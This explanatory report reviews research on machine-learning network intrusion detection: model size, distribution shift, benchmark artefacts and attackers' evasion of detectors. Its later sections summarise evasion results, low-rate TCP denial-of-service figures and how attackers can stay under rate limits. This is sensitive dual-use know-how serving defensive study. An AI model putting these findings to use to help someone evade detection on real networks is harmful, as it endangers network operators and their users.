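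The agreement on ARP spoofing is strong evidence that changing the model would not have helped in this test. It does not prove that 35.6% is the most these measurements allow, because Roy and Minu did not vary the threshold for raising an alarm. A classifier normally flags a flow if the flow is more likely than not to be an attack. The dataset has about 47 benign flows for every ARP-spoofing flow and 1,800 for every beaconing flow. Unless training corrects for this imbalance, the classifier flags a flow only if its measurements are at least roughly 47 times as common in ARP spoofing as in benign traffic, or 1,800 times as common in beaconing. A lower threshold might catch more of both attacks, but with more false alarms.

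LightGBM reached 99.50% on ARP spoofing when it also received the time of each flow, but only because the dataset's makers had recorded each attack at a separate time.

### Larger models

None of the models discussed so far is large by current AI standards. Shah, Ikram and colleagues (2026) tested size more directly in *Beyond Model Scaling*. They used transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, which can relate every item in a sequence to the others. Each input was a sequence of 32 flows from the same communication session. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

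| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1 | Flows per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on traffic only | 0.20 million | 85.4% | 1,390,000 |
| Trained on traffic only | 0.44 million | 94.1% | 890,000 |
| Trained on traffic only | 0.65 million | 94.7% | 400,000 |
| Trained on traffic only | 3.38 million | 93.4% | 130,000 |
| ModernBERT, pretrained on text | 149 million | 79.6% | 3,300 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, pretrained on text | 494 million | 80.2% | 5,200 |

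Larger models performed better up to about half a million parameters, but not beyond that. The two pretrained language models may have scored low partly because of the data's format. In a separate test with a fixed model, Shah and colleagues found that supplying the measurements as text instead of numbers lowered macro-F1 from 76.1% to 56.2%.

Grouping the flows differently had a larger effect. When Shah and colleagues built sequences by session instead of by time, the same model's macro-F1 more than doubled. A sequence built by time mixes unrelated connections, and its largest session supplied only 19% of the flows on average. However, this comparison favours grouping by session, because that method drops every session with fewer than 32 flows, so the two methods were not tested on the same traffic. Under session grouping, an attack that needs only a few flows would never reach the model.

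Language models can do better when they receive more than summary measurements. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Bui, Boffa and colleagues that gave the language model BERT the payload as well as addresses and ports. BERT beat the best of more than 50 combinations of classical models and settings by an average of five percentage points. On attacks from a later period, BERT's accuracy fell from 98% to 79% in the most favourable setup. Replacing BERT with Mistral-7B, a far larger model, brought no measurable gain.

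Even Mistral-7B is much smaller than the leading language models of late 2026, so these studies do not show how much a leading model could extract from measurements that still contain evidence of an attack.

### Encoders pretrained on traffic

Another approach is to pretrain a model on large amounts of network traffic instead of text. The model encodes packets as representations, which a classifier uses for a particular task. Much of this research is about identifying the application or service behind encrypted traffic, so it is only indirect evidence about detecting attacks.

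Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, re-examined such encoders, some with reported accuracies of up to 98%. They found that the encoders relied on shortcuts in the test data and performed poorly without them. The exception was their own Pcap-Encoder, a language model designed to extract information from protocol headers, though they doubt that such a complex model is practical. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that, in recent reassessments, removing such shortcuts lowered the accuracy of representative classifiers by more than 20 percentage points.

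Some of the weaknesses can be fixed. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) tested four pretrained encoders on five datasets and found that all four depended on the payload and responded inconsistently to changes in the measurements. Correcting the weaknesses it identified raised F1 scores by up to 35 percentage points without changing the architecture.

*NetVAD* (2026) makes a more favourable case for pretraining. It uses a pretrained encoder to detect anomalies without addresses or ports and reports a far lower false positive rate than earlier methods. But it attributes part of the improvement to how it prepares the input, which preserves patterns within packets, within bursts and across whole flows before the data reaches the encoder's main layers.

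### A language model against decision trees

Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that received each flow as text listing the names and values of 29 NetFlow measurements. They fine-tuned less than 1% of RoBERTa's parameters. When training and test traffic came from the same network, the models were almost tied, with F1 scores of 99.66% for XGBoost and 99.38% for RoBERTa on UNSW-NB15. XGBoost was about 5,800 times as fast.

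They then trained both models on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which comes from a different network. Each caught 87% of the attacks, but XGBoost wrongly flagged 27% of benign traffic and RoBERTa 78%. When the datasets were swapped, both caught less than 4% of attacks and did no better than chance overall.

RoBERTa did much better in a test of evasion. Atif and Ali moved each attack's adjustable measurements x part of the way towards μ, the average of benign traffic:

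- x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

They kept the values within plausible limits, for example by rounding packet counts to whole numbers. The false positive rates stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa because the benign traffic did not change.

| Share of the way to the benign average (ε) | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.66% | 99.38% |
| 0.2 | 61.91% | 96.75% |
| 0.5 | 77.20% | 94.48% |
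| 0.7 | 65.52% | 92.47% |

RoBERTa's detection of these attacks does not necessarily show that a more complex model defeats imitation, because Atif and Ali moved the attacks towards the benign average, which is not the same as matching benign traffic. If half of all benign flows have 2 packets and half have 20, the average is 11, which no benign flow has. RoBERTa still flagged attacks moved all the way to the average, so it evidently did not treat the average as normal. Blending attacks with the average can also put long decimals in fields that normally hold whole numbers, and a model that reads numbers as text might react to those decimals.

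The result shows that XGBoost is fragile when measurements move partway towards the benign average. Atif and Ali did not test the harder case, in which an attacker copies the measurements of individual benign flows. They also trained RoBERTa only once for each condition, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

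## Why do detectors trained on known attacks miss new variants?

Unlike an anomaly detector, a supervised detector is trained on examples of attacks, but what it learns from them applies only to similar attacks. When later traffic differs from the training data, the difference is called a distribution shift. Some shifts can be corrected just by changing the detection threshold, while others make the patterns the detector learned misleading.

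### What can change after training

Attacks may become rarer or more common without looking any different. Suppose half of the training flows are attacks, but only one flow in a thousand is an attack on the live network. The true and false positive rates stay the same because each depends on only one kind of traffic. But precision falls sharply, and a score that meant even odds of an attack in training now means odds of about 1 to 1,000. The detector still ranks flows correctly from least to most suspicious, so it only needs a higher threshold.

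Benign traffic may also change. In the earlier example of an attack that raises average jitter from 30 to 45 ms, a threshold of about 45.5 ms wrongly flags 0.1% of benign traffic and catches 46.4% of the attack. If average benign jitter rises to 35 ms, the same threshold flags 1.8% of benign traffic. The operator can restore the 0.1% rate by raising the threshold to about 50.5 ms, but the detector then catches only 13.8% of the attack because benign and attack jitter now overlap more.

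A new attack variant is hardest to detect when its measurements fall in a range where the training data contained only benign traffic. The detector in the earlier example learned to flag anything above 100 packets a second, so it classifies slower traffic as benign. It can therefore misclassify a slow denial-of-service attack with high confidence, and training it on more examples of floods would only reinforce the error.

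### A bound on the error after a shift

Learning theory gives a limit on how much a shift can hurt a classifier. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training data the source, S, and the data in use the target, T. Let H be the set of rules a learner can choose from, and let ε(h) be the share of traffic that rule h classifies wrongly. Then for every h in H:

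- ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the rule's error on the old traffic, which training tries to reduce.

The second term measures how much the traffic has changed in ways that matter to these rules. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of the old traffic and some fraction of the new traffic. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of rules, and it is at most twice the total variation distance.

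The last term, λ, is the joint error. It is the smallest total that any one rule in H can achieve when we add its errors on the old and new traffic:

- λ = min over h in H of (ε_S(h) + ε_T(h))

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. The error of h on new traffic is at most the error of h* there plus the share of new traffic on which h and h* disagree. That disagreement exceeds their disagreement on old traffic by at most ½d, and their disagreement on old traffic is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The error of h on new traffic is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½d + λ, since the errors of h* on old and new traffic sum to λ.

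An operator can estimate the divergence from unlabelled traffic by testing how well a classifier can tell old traffic from new. With finite samples, the bound gains another term, which shrinks as the samples grow. Estimating the joint error, however, requires correct labels for the new traffic. Without them, the operator can detect that traffic has changed but can't tell whether the old labels still apply.

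Suppose a detector knows only whether a flow's packet rate is low, medium or high. It trains on equal shares of benign traffic and floods, and then meets equal shares of benign traffic and a slow attack:

| Packet rate | Old traffic | New traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% benign | 20% benign, 50% slow attack |
| Medium | 30% benign | 30% benign |
| High | 50% flood | none |

The rule "flag high rates" makes no errors on the old traffic but misses the whole slow attack, so its error on the new traffic is 0.5. No rule does well on both. A rule that also flags low rates misclassifies 20% of the old traffic and 20% of the new, which gives the lowest possible total error, λ = 0.4.

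Many domain adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence by making the old data resemble the new, for instance by giving some training examples more weight. In this example, we could discard the floods and give the benign low-rate flows more weight until the old traffic also has 70% low rates and 30% medium rates. The divergence is then 0, but every low-rate example is still labeled "benign".

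| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Error on old traffic | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joint error λ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bound on error in new traffic | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Actual error in new traffic | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reweighting improves the bound, but the detector still misses every slow attack. Realigning the old examples cannot help, because they include no slow attacks.

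Labelled examples of the new attack would help, and Ben-David and colleagues show that the joint error, λ, matters less as training gives those examples more weight. Even then, a rule that flags low rates would also flag 40% of benign traffic, so only another measurement can separate the attack from that traffic. The joint error is defined for a particular set of rules, so if the attack's TCP window differs from that of benign traffic, a detector that measures the window may have a λ of 0.

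The bound has a weakness for intrusion detection because it counts errors over all traffic. If the slow attack made up one flow in a thousand, a detector could miss all of it and still have an error of only 0.1%, and λ would be no higher than 0.001. The example avoids this by giving benign and attack traffic equal weight.

Flood's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025), tests a realignment method proposed by Singla and colleagues, which trains one network to represent traffic so that a second network cannot distinguish old traffic from new. On UNSW-NB15, with 100 examples from a class of attacks absent from the main training data, Flood found that the method raised accuracy from 82% to 88%. But many flows in the "new" class were near-copies of flows in the old ones. After Flood removed these, along with some suspiciously predictive measurements, the method reached only 83.5%, while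 an ordinary network that trained for longer reached 84.4%.

### Trained until Thursday, tested on Friday

In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 150,000 flows from Monday to Thursday of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset and tested them on 100,000 from Friday. Friday's attacks were mainly a distributed flood and port scanning, in which an attacker probes a machine to see which of its services respond. When they instead mixed the days and split the flows at random, the LightGBM detector caught 99.8% of attacks.

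They used three sets of measurements: CICFlowMeter's conventional ones, entropy measures that describe how varied a flow is, and both together. The table includes the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Measurements | Attacks caught | Benign flows flagged | AUC |
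|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Conventional | 8.2% | 0.02% | 0.844 |
| LightGBM | Entropy | 18.6% | 2.23% | 0.648 |
| LightGBM | Both | 8.1% | 0.02% | 0.859 |
| Random forest | Conventional | 27.9% | 0.05% | 0.811 |
| Random forest | Entropy | 0.02% | 2.36% | 0.574 |
| Random forest | Both | 28.1% | 0.06% | 0.800 |

Combining the entropy and conventional measures made little difference to detection. The entropy measures are calculated from the conventional ones, so by the data processing inequality they cannot add information about an attack, although they can make existing information easier for a model to use.

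Much of LightGBM's failure to detect these attacks came from the threshold in use. Its AUC was 0.844, compared with 0.5 for a detector that can't distinguish attacks from normal traffic, so its scores do help separate the two. If the largest gap between the true and false positive rates at any threshold is t, the AUC can be at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2. An AUC of 0.844 therefore requires a gap of at least 44 percentage points at some threshold, but the gap at the threshold in use was only 8 points.

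A better threshold might still not make LightGBM a useful detector, because the AUC covers all false positive rates, including many that no operator would accept. If attack and benign scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.844 would mean catching only about 5% of attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate. LightGBM flagged 0.02% of benign flows, so an operator could lower its threshold somewhat, but the AUC does not show how many more attacks this would catch.

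Bouke and colleagues also tried to choose a better threshold using the training data. The new threshold made almost no difference, because attacks in the training data had high scores and most of Friday's attacks did not. An operator would have to set the threshold using recent benign traffic instead.

They then replayed all 703,000 of Friday's flows in order, split into 20 equal windows. LightGBM caught at most 0.5% of attacks in the six windows they label as the distributed flood, and 10% to 25% in the six they label as port scanning, with the conventional measurements. They probably swapped the two labels, because their results by attack type show the model catching 18.2% of the flood and 0.1% of the scanning. In the six worst windows, the AUC still ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, so the model usually ranked attacks above benign flows.

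The random forest with entropy measures failed differently. It flagged benign flows at over 100 times the rate at which it flagged attack flows, as one would expect if most of Friday's attacks fell in regions that the training data had marked as benign.

Another test left two types of attack, infiltration and botnet traffic, out of training. No model caught any of the 159 attack flows. With conventional measurements, the AUC was 0.755 for LightGBM but 0.431 for the random forest. The random forest therefore tended to rate these attacks as safer than benign traffic, and lowering its threshold would mostly add false alarms. The weighted F1 score, which averages the scores for benign and attack traffic in proportion to their share of the flows, was above 0.99 for both models because nearly all the test flows were benign.

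### From one denial-of-service attack to another

Even attacks with the same goal can differ too much for a detector trained on one to recognise another. *Evaluating the Generalization Gaps of Intrusion Detection Systems Across DoS Attack Variants* (2025) trained a random forest and a neural network on 50,000 benign flows and 50,000 flows from Hulk, a flood of web requests. It then tested both models on three other denial-of-service attacks, each mixed with an equal number of benign flows. With this balance, flagging everything or nothing gives 50% accuracy, and the true positive rate minus the false positive rate equals twice the accuracy minus 100%.

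| Attack in the test | Random forest, accuracy | Random forest, gap | Neural network, accuracy | Neural network, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenEye | 76.1% | 52 points | 71.1% | 42 points |
| Slowloris | 60.3% | 21 points | 49.7% | −1 point |
| Slowhttptest | 61.2% | 22 points | 50.3% | 1 point |

Both models did best on GoldenEye, which, like Hulk, sends complete web requests. The neural network did no better than chance on the two attacks that hold connections open. A badly chosen threshold cannot explain this, because each accuracy is the highest from several thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, compared on the test data itself. The random forest did best at 0.1, the lowest threshold tried, so a lower one might have improved its accuracy.

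The study compressed about 80 measurements into 19 combinations that preserved 95% of the variation in the training data, and the models received only these combinations. The compression may have discarded measurements that hardly vary between Hulk and benign traffic but could reveal Slowloris. The failures therefore do not prove that the original measurements lacked evidence of the missed attacks.

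### Moving attacks into the benign range

In *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, Zilouchian, Chavez and Koch (2026) tested how much a detector relied on a few measurements. They ranked the measurements in the NSL-KDD dataset by their influence on the model, then limited the most influential ones in each attack record to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of benign traffic. They lowered values above that range to the 95th percentile, raised values below it to the 5th, and left the rest unchanged.

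The model's score was the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates. A random ranking would score about the share of attacks in the test data, which is around half in NSL-KDD.

| Measurements limited | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|
| None | 0.998 |
| Top 5 | 0.615 |
| Top 10 | 0.579 |
| Top 20 | 0.631 |

In the worst case, the share of attacks the model caught fell from about 99% to 34%, and it missed more than 41,000. Every altered value could occur in benign traffic, so the model had evidently relied on attacks having a few extreme values.

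The model had not trained on altered attacks, so the test does not show that the alterations removed the evidence of an attack. Limiting values to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles leaves many attack records exactly at those limits, a pattern that a retrained model might easily detect. Zilouchian and colleagues also changed numbers in a table rather than network traffic, and some of the resulting combinations may be impossible in a working attack.

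### Artefacts in the 1999 DARPA data

Detectors that fail on new variants often score above 99% on standard benchmarks. One reason for the high scores is that the benchmarks contain artefacts, which are accidental differences between benign and attack traffic caused by how the dataset was made. A model that relies on these differences has learned a shortcut that works on the benchmark but not on a real network.

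Researchers have known about such artefacts for more than 20 years. In 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, that tested intrusion detectors on simulated traffic. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It checked one byte of each packet that opened a connection, and raised an alarm if that byte had a value absent from the training data.

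This detector caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms, when it used the third byte of the sender's address. That would have been competitive in the original evaluation, where the four best systems caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. After Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the detector caught none of the attacks.

The simulated benign traffic contained only 29 outside addresses that opened connections, whereas the real traffic contained 24,924. An unfamiliar address was therefore a good sign of an attack in the simulation, although such addresses are normal on a public server. Many attack packets could also be recognized by their time-to-live value, which was exactly one lower than in the background traffic because different machines had generated the two kinds of traffic.

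Similar problems persist in newer datasets such as UNSW-NB15. Bouke and colleagues found that the sender's time-to-live value alone separates attacks from benign traffic in that dataset with an AUC of 0.989, and Sarhan and colleagues had to leave out time to live.

### One tool, one setting, one web page

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven widely used datasets in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*. A common problem was that each attack came from an automated tool with fixed settings. All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 targeted the same default web page. In 97% of these flows, the server sent back 11,595 bytes, give or take 1%, an amount that did not occur in benign traffic.

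Flood used this dataset to re-examine LUCID, a neural network for detecting distributed denial-of-service attacks. LUCID reads ten measurements from each of the first ten packets of a flow. A random forest with only three measurements (total TCP size, total packet size and duration) matched its accuracy of 99.7%. Most of the remaining errors were failed connection attempts, and with those excluded the forest made no errors. This benchmark therefore could not show whether LUCID's design had any advantage.

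In *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) cite evidence that the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and several other datasets are mostly ineffective against well-configured web servers. They recommend that dataset makers vary the settings and timing of attacks to produce variants.

### Labels that size or time can predict

A detector can learn a shortcut that fails when an attack changes. In *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, Kostas, Just and Lones (2024) trained a decision tree to recognise a flood of UDP packets using only packet size. It was 100% accurate when the training and test packets came from the same recorded session, and also on another session where the flood's packets were similar in size. On a third session, where the flood's packets were different sizes, its accuracy was 3.2%. It put every packet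 in the same class, presumably benign, because it had not learned to associate the new sizes with attacks.

Timestamps can be just as revealing. In the Mirai recording that Mirsky and colleagues used to test Kitsune, all packets before a certain moment are benign and those after it are attacks, so Kostas and colleagues could classify them with 99.7% accuracy using only the timestamp.

Shortcuts can mislead even research on detecting new attacks. CADE, a system by Yang and colleagues, is designed to recognise traffic unlike anything in its training data. Flood reran it with and without the timestamp, on both the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset and a version with corrected labels and measurements. The table gives CADE's F1 score when each attack was left out of training.

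| New attack | Original, with time | Original, without time | Corrected, with time | Corrected, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 86.9% | 12.1% | 49.7% | 0% |
| Hulk | 99.97% | 76.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Infiltration | 99.99% | 5.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

On the original data, CADE relied heavily on the time of each flow. On the corrected data, it relied heavily on time only for password guessing, and it detected the other two attacks almost perfectly without timestamps. Errors in the dataset had therefore made some attacks look harder to detect than they were, and the timestamps had made password guessing look easier to detect.

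### Scores that hide false alarms

The DARPA evaluation allowed only ten false alarms a day, but many later studies report precision and recall without a false positive rate. In an example from Catillo and colleagues, a test set contains 10,000 attacks and 100 benign records. A detector that catches 9,900 of the attacks and wrongly flags 50 of the benign records has precision and recall of at least 99%, but its false positive rate is 50%.

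In another of their examples, a detector that misses two rare types of attack entirely has the same 99% overall recall as one that catches every instance of both.

### What remains without the shortcuts

Roy and Minu removed such shortcuts in their study of connected devices, which the previous section used to compare models. One machine had sent 99.5% of all attack flows other than ARP spoofing, so a model could do well by recognising that machine's address. Timestamps helped LightGBM detect ARP spoofing and raised its overall macro-F1 from 92.6% to 99.3%.

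Detection rates also depended on how researchers split the data. If they divide flows at random, flows from one recording end up in both the training and test sets. In Roy and Minu's tests, LightGBM caught 93.7% of attacks with a random split, compared with 79.7% when entire recordings were kept apart. The difference was largest when the model had ports and protocol details but no addresses. When it had only measurements of volume, size, timing and TCP flags, random splitting still added 5 percentage points.

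Removing addresses alone hardly changed LightGBM's macro-F1. Removing ports and protocol details as well raised it from 88.1% to 92.6%, which suggests that the model had been learning features of this particular test network. But the removal also hurt detection of DNS beaconing. With all 75 measurements, LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network each caught 27.8% of it. The models missed all of it only after Roy and Minu had removed the addresses, ports and protocol details.

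Roy and Minu attribute the 27.8% detection rate to models memorising the attacker's address. This is plausible, but the comparison removed ports and protocol details as well as addresses, so it cannot isolate the cause. The figure also rests on little evidence. The mean and standard deviation over three runs exactly match catching a third of the beacons in one run and a quarter in each of the other two, which may mean that the model recognised only one of a few recordings each time.

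The remaining measurements were not enough because each beacon consisted of ordinary DNS packets of 60 to 80 bytes and had a normal duration. The beacons were also rare, with 1,611 among more than a million benign flows. Roy and Minu suggest, but did not test, looking for patterns across many lookups over time, such as regular repetition. A detector that judges each flow separately cannot detect these patterns.

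## What does it cost an attacker to look normal?

Most of the attacks described so far escaped detection even though the attackers made no effort to hide them. An attacker who tries to hide an attack has to change it, which may weaken it. In an early version of this argument, Li and Das said that the work of removing every unfamiliar sequence would discourage mimicry. If an attack has to become harmless to look normal, failing to detect it matters little.

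### Where a rate limit caps the harm

A flood attack works by sending more traffic than its target can handle, so slowing it down weakens it. Suppose a web server can answer 10,000 requests a second, and a detector flags any visitor who sends more than one request every five seconds. A thousand attacking machines that stay within this limit can send at most 200 requests a second, or 2% of what the server can handle. The attacker would need more than 50,000 machines to overload it.

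The limit therefore forces an attacker who wants to stay hidden to use more machines, but these can be cheap. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) describes Aisuru, a network of between one and four million infected devices. Distributors rented out parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Law enforcement dismantled Aisuru in early 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026), though new variants of such networks keep appearing. An operator can still detect a distributed flood from the total traffic, but can't tell from that total which visitors to block.

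Other attacks tie up a resource instead of sending traffic at a high rate. The number of connections open at a server equals their arrival rate multiplied by how long they last. If a server can hold 1,000 connections and each lasts two seconds, an attacker must open 500 a second to fill it. If each lasts 100 seconds, ten a second are enough. A limit on new connections that stops the faster attack can therefore still allow the slower one.

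Password guessing needs even less traffic. A limit of one guess a minute still allows 1,440 guesses a day, so the attacker may still succeed, but later. A cap on failed logins would limit the harm directly, but only if the detector counts failed logins.

### A low average rate can do great damage

Some attacks cause far more disruption than the amount of traffic they send would suggest. *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks* (Kuzmanovic and Knightly, 2003) describes one that exploits TCP's response to congestion. When a TCP sender loses many packets at once, it stops and waits before trying again. Short bursts of attack traffic can cause such losses repeatedly, so the sender spends most of its time waiting and the connection stays nearly idle.

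They tested this on small networks in the United States and Switzerland, with one large download as the target. All speeds are in megabits per second.

| Position of the attacker | Download before | Download during attack | Attacker's average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same local network as the sender | 6.6 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| Same campus | 9.8 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Another city | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.91 |

In the last case, the victim lost more than nine megabits for each megabit of attack traffic. In the model, some versions of the attack with a higher average rate did less damage.

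Kuzmanovic and Knightly also simulated a router mechanism that finds and throttles high-bandwidth connections. With nine ordinary connections on the link, it acted only against versions of the attack that sent more traffic than they needed to. Total link use could also mislead an operator. In a simulation with 80 connections, it stayed above 90% even though the attack had severely slowed the connections with short round-trip times.

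The attack affected connections with long round-trip times much less, and some short web downloads finished faster because they fell between bursts. But Zhang's *Low Rate TCP Targeted DoS Attack Disrupts Internet Routing* showed in a testbed that such attacks can disrupt important connections, including the TCP sessions that routers use to exchange routes.

The bursts are intense while they last, so they can stand out from normal traffic if a detector measures rates over fractions of a second.

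### Measuring the harm that goes undetected

The true positive rate is zero by definition for an attacker who adapts to the detector and always stays below its threshold, so it is uninformative about such an attacker. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed measuring the damage the attacker can do. Their detectors protect physical plants by predicting each sensor reading and comparing the prediction with the actual reading.

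They plot two quantities for every alarm threshold:

- Vertical axis: the greatest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, such as the fall in a water supply's pH per minute.
- Horizontal axis: the expected time between false alarms.

A better detector has a lower curve, which means undetected attackers can do less harm for the same number of false alarms. The time between false alarms is also easier for operators to interpret than a false positive rate. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector makes a decision every second, but only about every 17 hours if it makes one every minute.

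Let r be the difference between a reading and its prediction. A stateless test judges each reading separately and raises an alarm if |r| exceeds a threshold τ. A stateful test adds up small differences, for instance with CUSUM, the running total that Tavakkoli and colleagues also used:

- Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ), with an alarm if S exceeds τ

The constant δ keeps the total near zero in normal operation. An attacker who falsifies readings can add an error of τ at every step against the stateless test, but against CUSUM can use up τ only once and then add no more than δ per step.

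Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker falsified a tank's level readings to make the tank overflow. The stateless test allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The stateful test could prevent spills with about 170 minutes between false alarms. That interval is a rough estimate because the attack-free recording lasted eight hours, long enough for only about three such alarms.

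The accuracy of the prediction also mattered. In an experiment on water acidity, a linear model combined with the stateful test caught every attack in an initial round of tests. But when attackers adapted, they could bring the water to a harmful pH of 5 in less than three minutes, even against a more detailed linear model. The best nonlinear model delayed this for more than five minutes but could not prevent it indefinitely.

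### An example with web traffic

The same kind of curve can describe a network detector. Suppose a server normally receives an average of 1,000 requests a second, with a standard deviation of 50, and the counts in different seconds are independent. One detector limits the total in each second, and another limits the average over each minute. Assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows how much benign traffic is arriving and adds just enough to reach the limit.

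| Time between false alarms | Hidden requests per second, one-second limit | Hidden requests per second, one-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 173 | 14 |
| 1 day | 212 | 21 |
| 30 days | 247 | 26 |

Averaging over a minute cuts the hidden traffic about tenfold, though the reduction would be smaller in real traffic, where busy seconds tend to follow one another.

If the one-minute limit is set to give one false alarm a day, an attacker could send a whole minute's allowance, about 1,240 requests, in a single second and more than double the normal load. The one-second limit would catch this, so an operator could use both limits and accept about two false alarms a day. The low-rate TCP attack uses bursts of this kind to do serious harm while keeping its average rate modest.

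The remaining 21 requests a second would add only 2% to the server's load in a flood, but they are enough for 1.8 million password guesses a day.

The cap on harm in the water plant also depends on the harm being measurable, since the attacker cannot overflow a tank without changing its level. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly the expected readings while driving the plant into any unsafe state. Nkiller2 has a similar advantage over Kitsune, because it does its harm through the TCP window, and limiting its packet rate or jitter does not limit that harm.

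### Imitating a whole protocol

The best evidence that imitation is difficult comes from censorship-evasion tools that disguise connections to Tor, an anonymity network, as Skype calls or web browsing. The imitator is someone avoiding a censor, and the censor runs the detector. In *The Parrot is Dead*, Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov (2013) examined three of these tools and found dozens of ways to recognise them, often from a single connection.

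Two of the tools, SkypeMorph and StegoTorus, reproduced the packet sizes of a Skype video call but left out the separate TCP control channel that accompanies every genuine call. StegoTorus also imitated a web server, but the imitation didn't resemble any web server in actual use.

According to Houmansadr and colleagues, a complete imitation would have to reproduce every side channel and the way activity in one channel affects another. It would also have to trigger the same related traffic, such as the name lookups that accompany web requests, and respond to errors exactly as one particular version of the real program does. The researchers call the approach "fundamentally flawed" because a censor needs to find only a few discrepancies.

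Brandon Wiley, who built another such tool, praised the paper but argued on a Tor mailing list that a system can be useful without meeting the standards of a research paper (Wiley, 2013). A discrepancy matters only if the opponent looks for it. For example, a detector that measured only packet sizes would not have detected the missing control channel.

Houmansadr and colleagues also recommend running the genuine program and hiding data inside its traffic. An attacker can do something similar by automating a real browser, which produces the right side channels and error responses on its own. The browser's behavior remains unusual, such as which pages it requests and in what order.

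### From numbers to packets

Another difficulty is that an attacker on the network cannot edit a detector's measurements directly. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space from the problem space, which contains the real objects, such as programs or packets. For a chosen list of measurements, there may be many real objects that produce it or none at all. A usable object also has to satisfy four conditions:

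- the attacker can make the necessary changes;
- the object still does what it did before;
- it looks plausible to a person who inspects it;
- the changes survive any cleaning or filtering before the model sees them.

Changing one measurement usually changes others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The flow in this report's first example had 40 packets in two seconds, averaging 600 bytes each. If an attacker padded the packets to an average of 700 bytes, the byte rate would also rise, from 12,000 to 14,000 bytes a second. To keep that rate unchanged, the attacker would have to send fewer packets, which might weaken the attack.

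These conditions make many evasion results look better for the attacker than they are. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026) altered the measurements of 4,788 denial-of-service records that a neural network had detected. They checked each altered record for impossible combinations of values, such as an average packet size larger than the maximum. The ranges in the table cover two ways of choosing the alterations, both at the largest change the researchers allowed.

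| Measurements altered | Records that evaded detection | Evading records that contradicted themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 72–81% | 98.7–99.97% |
| Timing | 60–61% | 2–56% |
| Both | 61–81% | 98.5–99.8% |

Almost none of the successful changes to volume could have come from real packets. The lower figures for timing are less informative, because seven of the eight checks test only bytes and packet lengths. The eighth caught timing values only when they described replies in a flow that had no replies.

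Espindola and colleagues also altered actual packet data and recomputed the measurements. Every record passed all the checks, as expected, because a program calculated the totals and averages from the same packets. A consistency check can therefore expose tampering with a detector's input, but it offers little protection against real traffic that an attacker has reshaped. The researchers did not report how many of the reshaped records evaded the detector, or test whether the attacks still worked.

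Producing working malware or network traffic is harder than editing the numbers a detector takes as input, but that difficulty doesn't reliably stop attackers. Pierazzi and colleagues modified working Android malware to evade a strong classifier and a version hardened against evasion, taking a few minutes per app on average. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* that automatically altered attack traffic evaded six existing detectors in most attempts.

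### Matching only what is measured

Imitating normal traffic in every respect is hard, but an attacker only has to match the properties the detector measures. How hard this is depends on which of those properties the attack needs in order to work. A flood from a few machines needs a high packet rate, so it is hard to hide from a detector that measures packet rate, while a patient password guesser can keep the rate normal with almost no difficulty. Counting failed logins hinders the password guesser but has little effect on the flood.

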